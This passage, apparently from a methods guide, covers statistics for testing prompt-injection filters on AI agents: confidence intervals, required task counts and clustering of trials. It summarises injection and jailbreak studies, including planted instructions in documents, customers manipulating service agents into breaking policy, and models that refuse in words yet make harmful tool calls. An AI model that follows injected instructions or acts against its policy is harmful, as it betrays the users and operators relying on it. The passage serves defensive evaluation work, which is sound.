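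Words that are common in attacks, such as "override" and "sudo" (a command that gives a user extra privileges), also appear in ordinary technical work. In another experiment in the same paper, ProtectAI's false-alarm rate was 13.8% on standard harmless prompts and 53.9% on harmless prompts containing three such words. Removing the words brought it down to 23.8%. A filter that causes few problems in banking could therefore block a lot of legitimate work in software development. The team should include harmless text that resembles an attack in its utility tests for each new domain.

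If utility falls along with ASR, the agent may simply have lost the ability to act. The team can test this by keeping the filter on and giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests.

### Patterns of results and the conclusions they allow

The examples below treat the ASRs as exact. Utility changes little unless the pattern says otherwise.

| Pattern | Banking ASR, filter off → on | Travel ASR, filter off → on | Conclusion |
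|---|---|---|---|
| High baselines and equal relative reductions | 60% → 6% | 50% → 5% | The filter works about equally well in both domains against these attacks. |
| Equal relative reductions but a low travel baseline | 60% → 6% | 10% → 1% | There is no sign that the filter loses effectiveness, but it prevents few attacks in travel. |
| Lower defended ASR but a smaller relative reduction | 60% → 6% | 10% → 4% | Fewer attacks get through in travel, but the filter stops a smaller share of those that would have succeeded. |
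| No successful attacks without the filter | 60% → 6% | 0% → 0% | The travel test provides no evidence about whether the filter stops attacks. |
| Small gap and high defended ASRs | 60% → 42% | 60% → 45% | The filter is weak in both domains. |
| Large gap but a substantial reduction in travel | 60% → 3% | 60% → 15% | The filter is less effective in travel but still stops three quarters of otherwise successful attacks. |
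| Low defended ASRs and a collapse in travel utility | 60% → 6% | 50% → 0% | The filter isn't usable in travel, and it may be blocking attacks only because it blocks most actions. |
| Higher ASR in travel with the filter on | 60% → 6% | 5% → 12% | The filter may help attackers in travel, so the team should test it on more tasks before using it there. |

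## Confidence intervals for one domain with few tasks

The patterns in the last table are based on exact ASRs, but a real test gives only an estimate, which needs a confidence interval. Many evaluators leave this out. Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

The methods below assume independent tasks with one trial each. The tasks don't have to be equally hard. If the team draws them at random from all similar tasks, the number of successful attacks still follows a binomial distribution, with the average ASR across all those tasks as its success probability. Repeated runs and tasks that share a document or a goal break these assumptions, and the next section covers them.

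### Five ways to compute the interval

Let n be the number of tasks, x the number of successful attacks and p = x/n the measured ASR. The textbook method is the normal-approximation interval, usually called the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval extends that far on each side of the measured ASR. The standard error is also calculated from the measured ASR, so the interval has no width when no attack succeeds. This is why the method gave "0%, plus or minus 0" in the earlier coin example. With 2 successes in 15, the interval runs from −3.9% to 30.5%, although an ASR can't be negative.

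The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. A computer draws 15 results at random from the 15 the team measured, allowing repeats, and records the ASR of the new set. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded ASRs. But resampling can't produce an outcome the team never observed, so if all 15 attacks failed, every new set contains 15 failures and the interval again has no width.

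Wilson's method considers each possible true ASR, q, and uses the standard error that would apply if q were correct. It keeps q in the interval if the measured ASR is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Suppose no attack succeeded in 15 tasks. If the true ASR were 20%, the standard error would be 10.3 points and the measured 0% would be 1.94 standard errors away, so 20% stays in. At 21% the distance is 2.00, so 21% is out. Solving for the exact limits gives:

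(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With no successes, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 15 tasks, that is 3.84/18.84, or 20.4%. With 2 successes in 15 tasks, the formula gives an interval of (0.2614 ± 0.2144)/1.2561, or 3.7% to 37.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true ASR at which x or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is the ASR at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance, or zero if there were no successes. For 0 in 15, the upper limit solves (1 − q)^15 = 0.025, which gives 21.8%. Whatever the true ASR is, it falls above the upper limit at most 2.5% of the time and below the lower limit at most 2.5% of the time, so coverage never falls below 95%.

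The fifth method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each ASR was before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every ASR from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1. The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. It still has width when no attacks succeed, because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. Statisticians call this a credible interval. If the prior was reasonable, the true ASR has a 95% probability of being inside it.

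| Method | 0 successes in 15 | 2 successes in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −3.9% to 30.5% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 33.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 20.4% | 3.7% to 37.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 21.8% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.2% to 20.6% | 4.0% to 38.3% |

The last three methods differ by less than three percentage points at either end. SciPy, a free Python library, can compute all three. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the Agresti-Coull interval, which can be calculated by hand. It adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. A result of 0 in 15 becomes 2 in 19, which gives an upper limit of 24.3%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends adjustments of this kind for small samples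 and for rates close to 0% or 100%.

### How many failed attacks it takes to support a limit

A safety claim usually concerns only the upper limit, since nobody objects if the ASR turns out lower than reported. A one-sided 95% limit therefore allows the whole 5% chance of error at the top. If each attack has a chance q of succeeding, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The one-sided limit after n failures is the q at which this probability is 5%:

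(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 15 tasks it gives 20%, compared with an exact limit of 18.1%. The rule always gives a higher limit than the exact calculation, so it is conservative.

To get the limit below 5%, the team needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4 tasks, which rounds up to 59. A two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the top, so the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7 and the number of tasks rises to 72. The team needs all 72 because the filter's written claim requires the whole 95% interval to be below 5%. The team could have chosen a one-sided limit instead, but only before seeing the results.

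| Limit on ASR | Rule of three | Tasks with no success, one-sided 95% limit | Tasks with no success, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 60 | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 368 |

If each user task counts once, none of AgentDojo's suites is large enough to show that the ASR in its domain is below 5%, even if every attack fails.

Planning for 59 tasks is also risky for a team with a good filter. If the true ASR is 1%, the chance that all 59 attacks fail is only 55%, and a single successful attack pushes the upper limit above 5%. The team can instead plan a larger test that allows one or two successful attacks. In each row below, a filter with a true ASR of 5% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

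| Tasks | Successes allowed | Chance that a filter with a 1% ASR passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The team has to fix the number of tasks in advance. If it plans for 59, sees one success and then extends the test to 93, it gives a bad filter a second chance to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

Estimating a low ASR precisely takes far more tasks than showing that it is below some limit. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) stresses that the margin of error should be judged against the size of the rate. A margin of one point is excellent for an ASR of 50%, but for an ASR of 2% it leaves a range from 1% to 3%, and even achieving that margin would take about 750 tasks.

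### How the methods perform in simulations

In a simulation, researchers choose the true rate, so they can count how often each method's interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this for benchmark scores in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the whole simulation five times.

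With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wald and bootstrap coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to the right coverage at every number of questions, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

Zero-width intervals explain most of the shortfall at 100 questions. When every accuracy is equally likely, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely too, so the answers are all right or all wrong in 2 datasets out of 101. The Wald interval for those datasets has zero width and misses the true accuracy. With 10 questions, this happens in 2 datasets out of 11. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width Wald intervals for real models on a mathematics competition with 15 questions.

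The result for Bayesian intervals follows partly from the study's design. If the prior matches the distribution that produced the true rates, 95% credible intervals must contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions while keeping a uniform prior for the intervals. The intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. None of these distributions was concentrated near zero, where a good defence's failure rate should be, and the lowest mean was about 17%.

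Arawjo's simulations are closer to defence testing because they put more weight on extreme rates. He used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%, and generated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. This is how often intervals with a stated level of 95% contained the true rate:

| Method | Simulated data, 15 items | Simulated data, 100 items | Real benchmark results, 15 items |
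|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| t-interval | 72.2% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% |

The t-interval is a Wald interval with a larger multiplier to allow for small samples, about 2.14 instead of 1.96 for 15 items. This hardly helps, because when all the items succeed or all fail, the standard error is zero and the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier. At Arawjo's 12 rates, this happens in about 27% of sets of 15, which accounts for almost all of the Wald interval's shortfall in coverage.

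For the last column, Arawjo drew small subsets from the results of large benchmarks and treated the average over the whole benchmark as the true rate. The failures are milder there, so 69% coverage isn't a general property of the bootstrap at 15 items. Coverage could be even lower for a good defence. If the true ASR is 5%, 46% of tests with 15 tasks will have no successful attacks, so Wald and bootstrap coverage can't exceed 54%.

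The two studies found similar coverage for the Wald interval at 100 items (92.5% and 91.3%), even though they chose their true rates very differently. Both advise against the Wald interval and the bootstrap in small samples, and both find that Wilson works well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals, while Arawjo chose Wilson over a similarly accurate Bayesian method because he wanted his package to avoid Bayesian methods where possible. These simulations assume that items are independent and scored correctly, so they don't show that a Wilson interval would have 95% coverage on AgentDojo's overlapping pairs.

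Arawjo's package, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 items. He describes this cut-off as only loosely based on his simulations. The travel team has just enough tasks to meet it, but the 12 travel pairs in the SecPO test of adaptive attacks would not. An evaluator with 12 independent tasks can still use a Clopper-Pearson interval, since its guarantee holds for any number of tasks, but the interval will be wide. If all 12 attacks fail, its upper limit for the attack success rate is 26.5%.

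### Wilson or Clopper-Pearson for a safety claim

Wilson intervals average roughly 95% coverage across many possible true rates, but coverage can be lower at a particular rate. Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage at every rate, so they are wider. In Arawjo's simulations, Wilson averaged 95.3% coverage and fell to 90.8% in the worst combination of rate and sample size. Clopper-Pearson averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's.

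*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) concludes that Clopper-Pearson is the right choice when being conservative is essential, but not in most practical cases. An institute that publishes hundreds of intervals for many defences can reasonably care about average coverage. But if a team is about to install one filter, there is a single unknown ASR, and good coverage at other ASRs doesn't help if Wilson's coverage is poor at that one.

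For a low ASR, however, Wilson's worst errors are at the lower limit. Suppose the true ASR is 1.1% and the team tests 15 tasks. One successful attack puts Wilson's lower limit at 1.2%, just above the true value. The interval therefore contains the true ASR only if no attack succeeds, so coverage is 85%. Arawjo's simulations didn't include this case, because their lowest rate was 2%. An interval that is too high makes the filter look worse than it is, so this error can't lead anyone to install an unsafe filter.

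Wilson's upper limits do better. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), which checks the two ends of an interval separately, finds Wilson's upper limit a little cautious when the true rate is small and too low when it is near 100%. With 15 tasks, a filter whose ASR is just above Wilson's limit of 20.4% would have no successes 3.3% of the time, more than the 2.5% target. With 46 or more tasks, Wilson's limit after no successes is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's. The team would need 73 tasks with Wilson and 72 with Clopper-Pearson to get the upper limit of a two-sided interval below 5% after no successes.

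The choice matters more for one-sided limits. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in Wilson's formula gives a one-sided 95% limit, and the team would then need only 52 tasks without a success, instead of 59, to get below 5%. But a filter with an ASR of exactly 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time, so the test needs fewer tasks only because its error rate is higher than the stated 5%.

Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better default for a claim that the ASR is below some limit. When no attacks succeed, using it raises the upper limit by at most a percentage point or two at these sample sizes, and it removes one possible objection to the result. Like any interval, it doesn't account for judge errors.

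### How much the prior matters when no attack succeeds

Bowyer and colleagues chose a uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars, but with no successes in 15 tasks, the prior still has a large effect. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice for people who want to keep their own beliefs out of the analysis, and it gives much more weight than the uniform prior to rates near 0% and 100%. A team that expects its filter to work might instead use Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%.

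| Prior | Upper end of 95% interval after 0 in 15 | Posterior probability that ASR is below 5% | Chance of 0 in 15 if the true ASR is at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.6% | 56% | 3.1% |
| Jeffreys | 15.2% | 79% | 8.5% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 10.3% | 83% | 19.6% |

Bayesian methods are attractive because they give the probability in the third column, which is what most people want to know about the filter. But two priors that are both meant to express no opinion give probabilities of 56% and 79% from the same 15 failed attacks. The last column shows the drawback of a smaller upper limit. If the true ASR is just above 10.3%, the team would see no successes about a fifth of the time, and the interval from the third prior would then exclude the true ASR.

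The Beta(1, 19) prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 18 failed attacks that nobody ran. To get the upper end of the interval below 5% with 15 real tasks, the team would need to add 56 such attacks instead of 18. That could be legitimate if the attacks had actually been run in a very similar domain. But using evidence from banking as a prior for travel assumes that the filter transfers, which is what the team is trying to test.

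*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) narrows Clopper-Pearson intervals until their average coverage is 95% over the rates that are likely under a prior. These intervals do better than Wilson and Jeffreys intervals if the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, but their coverage may be poor if it isn't. That makes them a poor fit for a safety test, where the team most needs to detect an unexpectedly high ASR.

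With more data, the difference between the two priors' upper limits shrinks in percentage points, but the relative difference does not. After 150 failed attacks, the upper limit is 2.4% with the uniform prior and 1.7% with the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior's limit is still more than a third higher, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

Bayesian intervals can also exclude a true ASR near zero whatever the result. With a uniform prior and 15 tasks, the lower end is never below 0.16%, so the interval never contains a true ASR of 0.1%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* objects to Bayesian intervals for this reason. The usual fix is to set the lower end to zero when there are no successes, which doesn't change the upper end.

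### Rebuilding intervals from published percentages

Many papers report an ASR and a number of test cases but no interval. A reader can often work out the number of successes and compute the interval. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, do this for their own results. They trained language models to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. In an appendix, they multiply each reported percentage by the number of cases, round to the nearest whole number and apply the Clopper-Pearson method. These are some of the results for their defended 70-billion-parameter model:

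| Benchmark | Cases | Reported ASR | Rebuilt count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP (web browsing), attacker's goal completed | 84 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.00% to 4.30% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 208 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.01% to 2.65% |
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 949 | 1.9% | 18 | 1.13% to 2.98% |
| TaskTracker (instructions hidden in text) | 31,134 | 0.2% | 62 | 0.15% to 0.26% |

The AgentDojo count must be 18, because no other whole number out of 949 rounds to 1.9%. The TaskTracker count could be anything from 47 to 77, since all of these round to 0.2% of 31,134, and allowing for all of them would widen the interval to between 0.11% and 0.31%. In general, you can work out the count from a percentage with one decimal place if there are fewer than 1,000 cases, and from a whole percentage if there are fewer than 100. Authors can avoid the problem by publishing the counts.

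This calculation can also expose a misunderstanding about the data. A paper can't get an ASR of 10% from one trial on each of 15 tasks, because one success gives 6.7% and two give 13.3%. A reader who finds such a figure can check for repeated runs, excluded tasks or a different number of tasks.

The WASP row shows why a reader should calculate the interval for the undefended baseline too. Without the defence, attackers completed their goal in 2 of 84 cases (2.4%, interval 0.29% to 8.34%). Because this baseline was so low, the fall to 0% is only weak evidence that the defence works. WASP also records whether the agent was diverted towards the attacker's goal at any point, even if it never completed it. That rate fell from 17 cases (20.2%) to 1 (1.2%), which is much stronger evidence.

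The intervals also treat every case as independent. But WASP's 84 cases pair 42 attacker goals with only two user tasks, so the true uncertainty about new tasks is probably larger.

### Choosing a method

The same 15 failed attacks can give an upper limit on the attack success rate of 0% to 24%, depending on the method. The team's written claim should therefore state the method, the confidence level and whether the limit is one-sided.

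| Situation | Method | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the ASR is below a limit | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided or two-sided | Fix the number of tasks and the limit in advance. |
| Describing the ASR in a domain or plotting several domains | Wilson | Coverage is about 95% on average, not at every ASR. |
| Checking a result of no successes in your head | Rule of three | It gives a one-sided limit and needs zero successes. |
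| Calculating an interval by hand | Agresti-Coull | The upper limit may be noticeably higher than with other methods. |
| Stating the probability that the ASR is below a limit | Beta posterior | Show the result for at least two priors. |
| Reading a paper that gives only a percentage | Rebuild the count, then Clopper-Pearson | With 1,000 cases or more, several counts may fit. |
| Fewer than 15 tasks | Report the count with a Clopper-Pearson interval | The interval will be too wide for most safety claims. |
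| Several hundred tasks, with many successes and many failures | Any of the five | The Wald interval still fails if successes are rare. |
| Several runs per task, or tasks that share documents or goals | None of these applied to the raw number of trials | The interval would be too narrow for a claim about new tasks. |

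## Counting independent tasks rather than trials

The intervals in the last section depend heavily on the number of independent tasks. Suppose the travel team makes ten attempts on each of its 15 booking tasks and all 150 fail. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 2.4% if the team counts 150 trials, but 21.8% if it counts 15 tasks. Trials on the same task form a cluster because they tend to succeed or fail together, so the right count is usually between 15 and 150.

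### How a few tasks become thousands of trials

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested defences against injections that imitate the document around them, such as a fake analyst's comment in a fund report. The benchmark has 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general work. Pai ran each task on three models, with two kinds of attack, under seven conditions (no defence and six defences). Six of the conditions used two versions of the attack text, and the other used one. That makes 3,510 trials, 78 for each task.

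In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied whether models that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out by calling a tool. They wrote seven jailbreak scenarios for each of six domains. They ran each scenario 324 times, combining three system prompts, two wordings, six models, three levels of monitoring and three repeats. Including two harmless control scenarios per domain and excluding failed runs, they had 17,420 results, but still only seven attack scenarios per domain.

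Researchers can also multiply the count while building the tasks. For *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 attacks in which a customer tries to talk a shop's service agent into breaking its policy. A program made eight more versions of each by changing names, account values and order numbers, which gave 153 attack tasks. The researchers then varied the customer's tone and the number of turns, and added conversations that begin with an unrelated legitimate request. The benchmark has 2,024 attack tasks, all derived from the original 17.

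These totals aren't wrong, and the repetition is often useful. The evaluator just has to know what each kind adds.

| What the evaluator repeats | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack on the same task | How much the outcome varies between runs | Whether other tasks are easier to attack |
| The attack with new wording | Whether the defence depends on the wording | Whether other tasks are easier to attack |
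| The task with new names and numbers | Whether the result depends on surface details | Whether other kinds of request are easier to attack |
| The user task with a new attacker goal | Whether the defence stops different goals | Whether other user tasks are easier to attack |
| The test on another model | How well the defence works on that model | How it does on new tasks with any model |

In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' results, the failure rate varied much more between attacks than between repeated runs. They count a failure when the agent takes a forbidden action or doesn't finish the legitimate part of the request. When they ran about 90 attack tasks three times, the failure rate had a standard deviation between runs of 1.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across the 17 original attacks, the average failure rate over six models ranged from 0% to 93%. Choosing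 a different set of 17 attacks could therefore have changed the overall failure rate much more than rerunning the same ones.

Testing more models also adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. A booking task that is hard to attack on one model is probably hard to attack on another.

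### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly trials in the same cluster agree, where each task is a cluster. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0, two trials on the same task are no more alike than trials on different tasks. At ρ = 1, every trial on a task has the same outcome, so trials after the first add no information.

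In the earlier booking example, the variance between tasks was 0.04 and the variance within them was 0.05, so ρ = 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 0.44.

Suppose each cluster has m trials and each outcome has variance σ². The total number of successes in a cluster has a variance made up of m separate variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials. This adds up to mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent trials would give mσ², so clustering multiplies the variance by

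design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision as the trials actually run. It equals the number of trials divided by the design effect. With ten attempts on each of the 15 booking tasks, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.44, or about 5, so the 150 trials give the same precision as 30 independent ones. With 100 attempts on each task, the effective sample size rises only to 33. It cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is about 34 here.

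Grouped by user task, AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs form 16 clusters of nine. If ρ = 0.3 within a user task, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the 144 pairs are worth about 42 independent observations. The value of 0.3 is only an assumption, and the answer changes quickly with it:

| ρ within a user task | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper end of 95% interval if every attack fails |
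|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 144 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 80 | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 42 | 8.4% |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 25 | 13.7% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 16 | 20.6% |

Values of ρ above 0.3 do occur. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used nine versions of each attack, giving the customer a different name and order number in each. For a single model, their interval extends about 7 to 8 points either side of the estimate when they treat the 153 attack tasks as independent, and about 18 points when they treat the versions of each attack as a cluster. Squaring the ratio of the two widths gives a design effect of 5 to 7, so ρ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 and the 153 tasks provide only about as much information as 23 to 30 independent ones.

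Clustering matters less when the clusters are small, though it can still change a borderline result. Pai's comparisons of a defence with no defence use 90 trials on each side, with every task counted twice, so the design effect is at most 2. Rewriting documents in neutral language cut successful attacks on Claude Haiku from 13 in 90 to 4 in 90, and Pai's test gives a probability of 0.039 that so large a difference would arise by chance. If the two versions of each attack always had the same outcome, the counts would be about 7 and 2 in 45, and the same test would give about 0.16. On Gemini, successful attacks fell from 19 to 3, and the same adjustment would raise the probability from 0.0004 to about 0.03. The correct probabilities lie between the reported and adjusted values. The test also doesn't account for both sides using the same tasks, and a paired test, which the next section covers,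 would usually recover some precision.

Cartagena and Teixeira compared system prompts by pooling scenarios, wordings and repeats for each model. They also rechecked their tests with one run per configuration. This is a sensible check for repeated runs, but it keeps both wordings of each scenario, so related trials still count separately. A rougher check is to count each of the 42 jailbreak scenarios once. The standard error of a difference between two prompts is then at most about 11 points. For one model, the share of trials with no forbidden tool call varied by 57 points between prompts, which is far too much for clustering to explain. The range for the most robust model was 21 points, which is weaker evidence of a real difference.

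### When pairs also share attacker goals

Grouping the banking pairs by user task solves only half of the problem, because each attacker goal also appears in 16 pairs, one for each user task. If a filter fails to recognise one goal, such as changing the user's password, it may fail on many of those pairs.

A banking pair therefore has eight others that share its user task and 15 others that share its goal. If the two sources of agreement add together, the design effect becomes

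1 + 8 × ρ(task) + 15 × ρ(goal)

With ρ = 0.3 for tasks and a modest 0.1 for goals, this is 1 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.9, and the 144 pairs are equivalent to about 29 independent observations instead of 42. Writing more user tasks for the same nine goals could never raise that number above 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90, however many were added.

The number of pairs can be far larger than the effective sample size. With the same two correlations, when the workspace suite grew from 240 pairs to 560, its effective sample size rose only from about 38 to about 64.

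As with tasks and domains, the goals count as a sample only if the claim extends to other goals. If a bank cares only about these nine goals, the team can leave out the goal term.

### Computing an interval that allows for clusters

Suppose the team makes ten attempts on each booking task with the filter on. All the attempts fail on 12 of the 15 tasks. One attempt succeeds on the thirteenth task, four on the fourteenth and all ten on the fifteenth. That is 15 successes in 150 trials, an ASR of 10%.

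The team first averages the trials within each task, which turns the 150 outcomes into 15 task averages: twelve zeros, 10%, 40% and 100%. These averages have a standard deviation of 27.0 points, and dividing by √15 gives a standard error of 7.0 points. Treating the trials as independent would have given 2.4 points. Anthropic recommends this step whenever a model answers the same question several times, and notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, does it automatically when the user sets its repeat option. The method is simple and hard to get wrong, and it loses nothing if every task has the same number of trials.

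Miller recommends **cluster-robust standard errors** for related questions, and they also work when clusters differ in size. The team subtracts the overall ASR from each outcome and adds up the differences within each task. If trials were independent, positive and negative differences would mostly cancel, but differences within a cluster tend to have the same sign, so they add up. Here the totals are −1 for each of the twelve tasks with no successes, then 0, 3 and 9 for the other three. The team squares these totals and adds them to get 102, then takes the square root and divides by 150. This gives a standard error of 6.7 points, close to the result of the first method.

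The cluster should be whatever the evaluator sampled, which Anthropic calls the unit of randomisation. In the booking test the cluster is the task, and in TACT-Bench it is the original attack. Anthropic found that clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as ordinary ones on some popular benchmarks, so those benchmarks' questions gave less precision than a ninth as many independent questions would. For AgentDojo's pairs, the team can calculate the variance once with user tasks as clusters and once with goals as clusters, add the two, and subtract the ordinary variance, because the sum includes it twice.

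The clustered bootstrap resamples whole tasks. It draws 15 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and takes all ten trials of each. For the booking data, the resulting interval runs from 0% to about 25%.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a benchmark of attacks that distort a task already in progress. In one case, a buyer in a refund dispute submits evidence citing a false policy to inflate the refund. The benchmark has 90 cases, each with one attack that combines several false reasons and up to 18 others that vary the reason and the wording. Across five models with no defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of 7,165 runs.

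If the 7,165 runs were independent, the interval would extend about 0.9 points either side. Zhang and colleagues drew 90 cases at random 10,000 times, keeping every attack on a case together, and got an interval from 13.3% to 21.1%. This interval is more than four times as wide as the one for independent runs, so the 7,165 runs give about as much precision as 360 independent ones. Each of the three environments has only 28 to 31 cases, so an interval for one environment would extend about 7 points either side if its cases vary as much as the whole set.

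Resampling can also change a conclusion. Averaged over six models, Hashemi Rad and colleagues' attack caused 14.1 points more failures than the strongest of four rival attacks. When they resampled the 17 original attacks, the interval for this difference ran from −0.2 to 29.2 points. Their attack is probably stronger, but 17 original attacks are not quite enough to rule out no difference.

A beta-binomial model can describe how ASR varies between tasks. It assumes that each task has its own ASR, drawn from a beta distribution, and that trials on a task are independent once that ASR is fixed. The beta distribution has two unknown parameters, the average ASR over all tasks (θ) and a concentration (d). When d is large, tasks have nearly the same ASR. In this model ρ = 1/(1 + d), so a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 2.3.

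Bowyer and colleagues fit the model with a Bayesian method that takes only a few lines of code. They draw many pairs of θ and d from a prior and weight each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes on each task. They then resample the pairs in proportion to their weights and take the interval for θ from the resampled pairs. Unlike the other three methods, this method can't produce a limit below 0% or an interval with no width.

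A quick substitute is to put the effective sample size into Wilson's formula. In the booking data, squaring the ratio of the unrounded standard errors (about 7.0 and 2.4) gives a design effect of 8.1, so the 150 trials have an effective sample size of about 18.5.

| Method | 95% interval for 15 successes in 150 |
|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring clusters | 6.2% to 15.8% |
| Task averages, with a multiplier for 15 tasks | −4.9% to 24.9% |
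| Cluster-robust error, with the usual 1.96 | −3.2% to 23.2% |
| Resampling whole tasks | 0% to 25.3% |
| Wilson with the effective sample size | 2.7% to 31.1% |

The four intervals that allow for clusters differ, but all have an upper end above 23%, so the team would be wrong to tell a customer that the ASR is probably below 16%.

### Fifteen clusters are few

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals in a simulation like the one for independent questions. In small samples, the ordinary normal-approximation intervals and the cluster-robust ones contained the true average too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only the Bayesian one based on a clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

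This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian method than it sounds, because they generated the data from the same beta-binomial model and priors that the method assumes. As with independent questions, good average coverage in that case mainly confirms that the code works. They also drew data from different priors and report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation. That is stronger evidence, although success rates on real tasks may not follow a beta distribution at all.

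The simulation was also a severe test, because its prior for d implies a ρ above 0.3 in about 90% of the simulated datasets and above 0.59 in half of them. Cluster-robust errors should do better when tasks are more alike.

Cluster-robust methods are unreliable when there are few clusters, however many observations each one contains. Economists know this problem well because they often analyse data from a few dozen states or schools. Rules of thumb for how many clusters are too few range from about 20 to about 50, and a domain with 15 or 16 tasks falls below all of them.

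Part of the problem is that the method estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, and this estimate tends to be too low when there are few clusters. With 15 equal clusters whose averages follow a bell curve, the basic formula with a multiplier of 1.96 gives about 92% coverage instead of 95%. With four clusters it gives about 81%, which is one reason claims about new domains need other methods. The standard correction is to multiply the variance by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of clusters, and to replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Working from task averages, as in the table, includes both corrections.

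Another correction, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps every cluster but randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviation from the value being tested. It often works better than the basic formula when clusters are few and similar in size.

None of these methods helps much when vulnerable tasks are rare. Suppose the filter fails completely on one booking task in ten and never on the others. About 21% of random sets of 15 tasks contain no vulnerable task, and the filter stops every attempt on those sets, whether the team makes 15 attempts or 15,000. The task averages are all zero, so the first three methods give an interval with no width. The data also contain almost no information about ρ, so the width of a Bayesian interval depends heavily on its prior.

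The team can still get a valid limit by counting each task once, as a success for the attacker if any of the ten attempts worked. The 21.8% limit for no successes in 15 tasks then applies to the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts. The ASR for a single attempt can't be higher than that share, so the limit holds for it too, whatever ρ is.

### What this means for the filter's written claim

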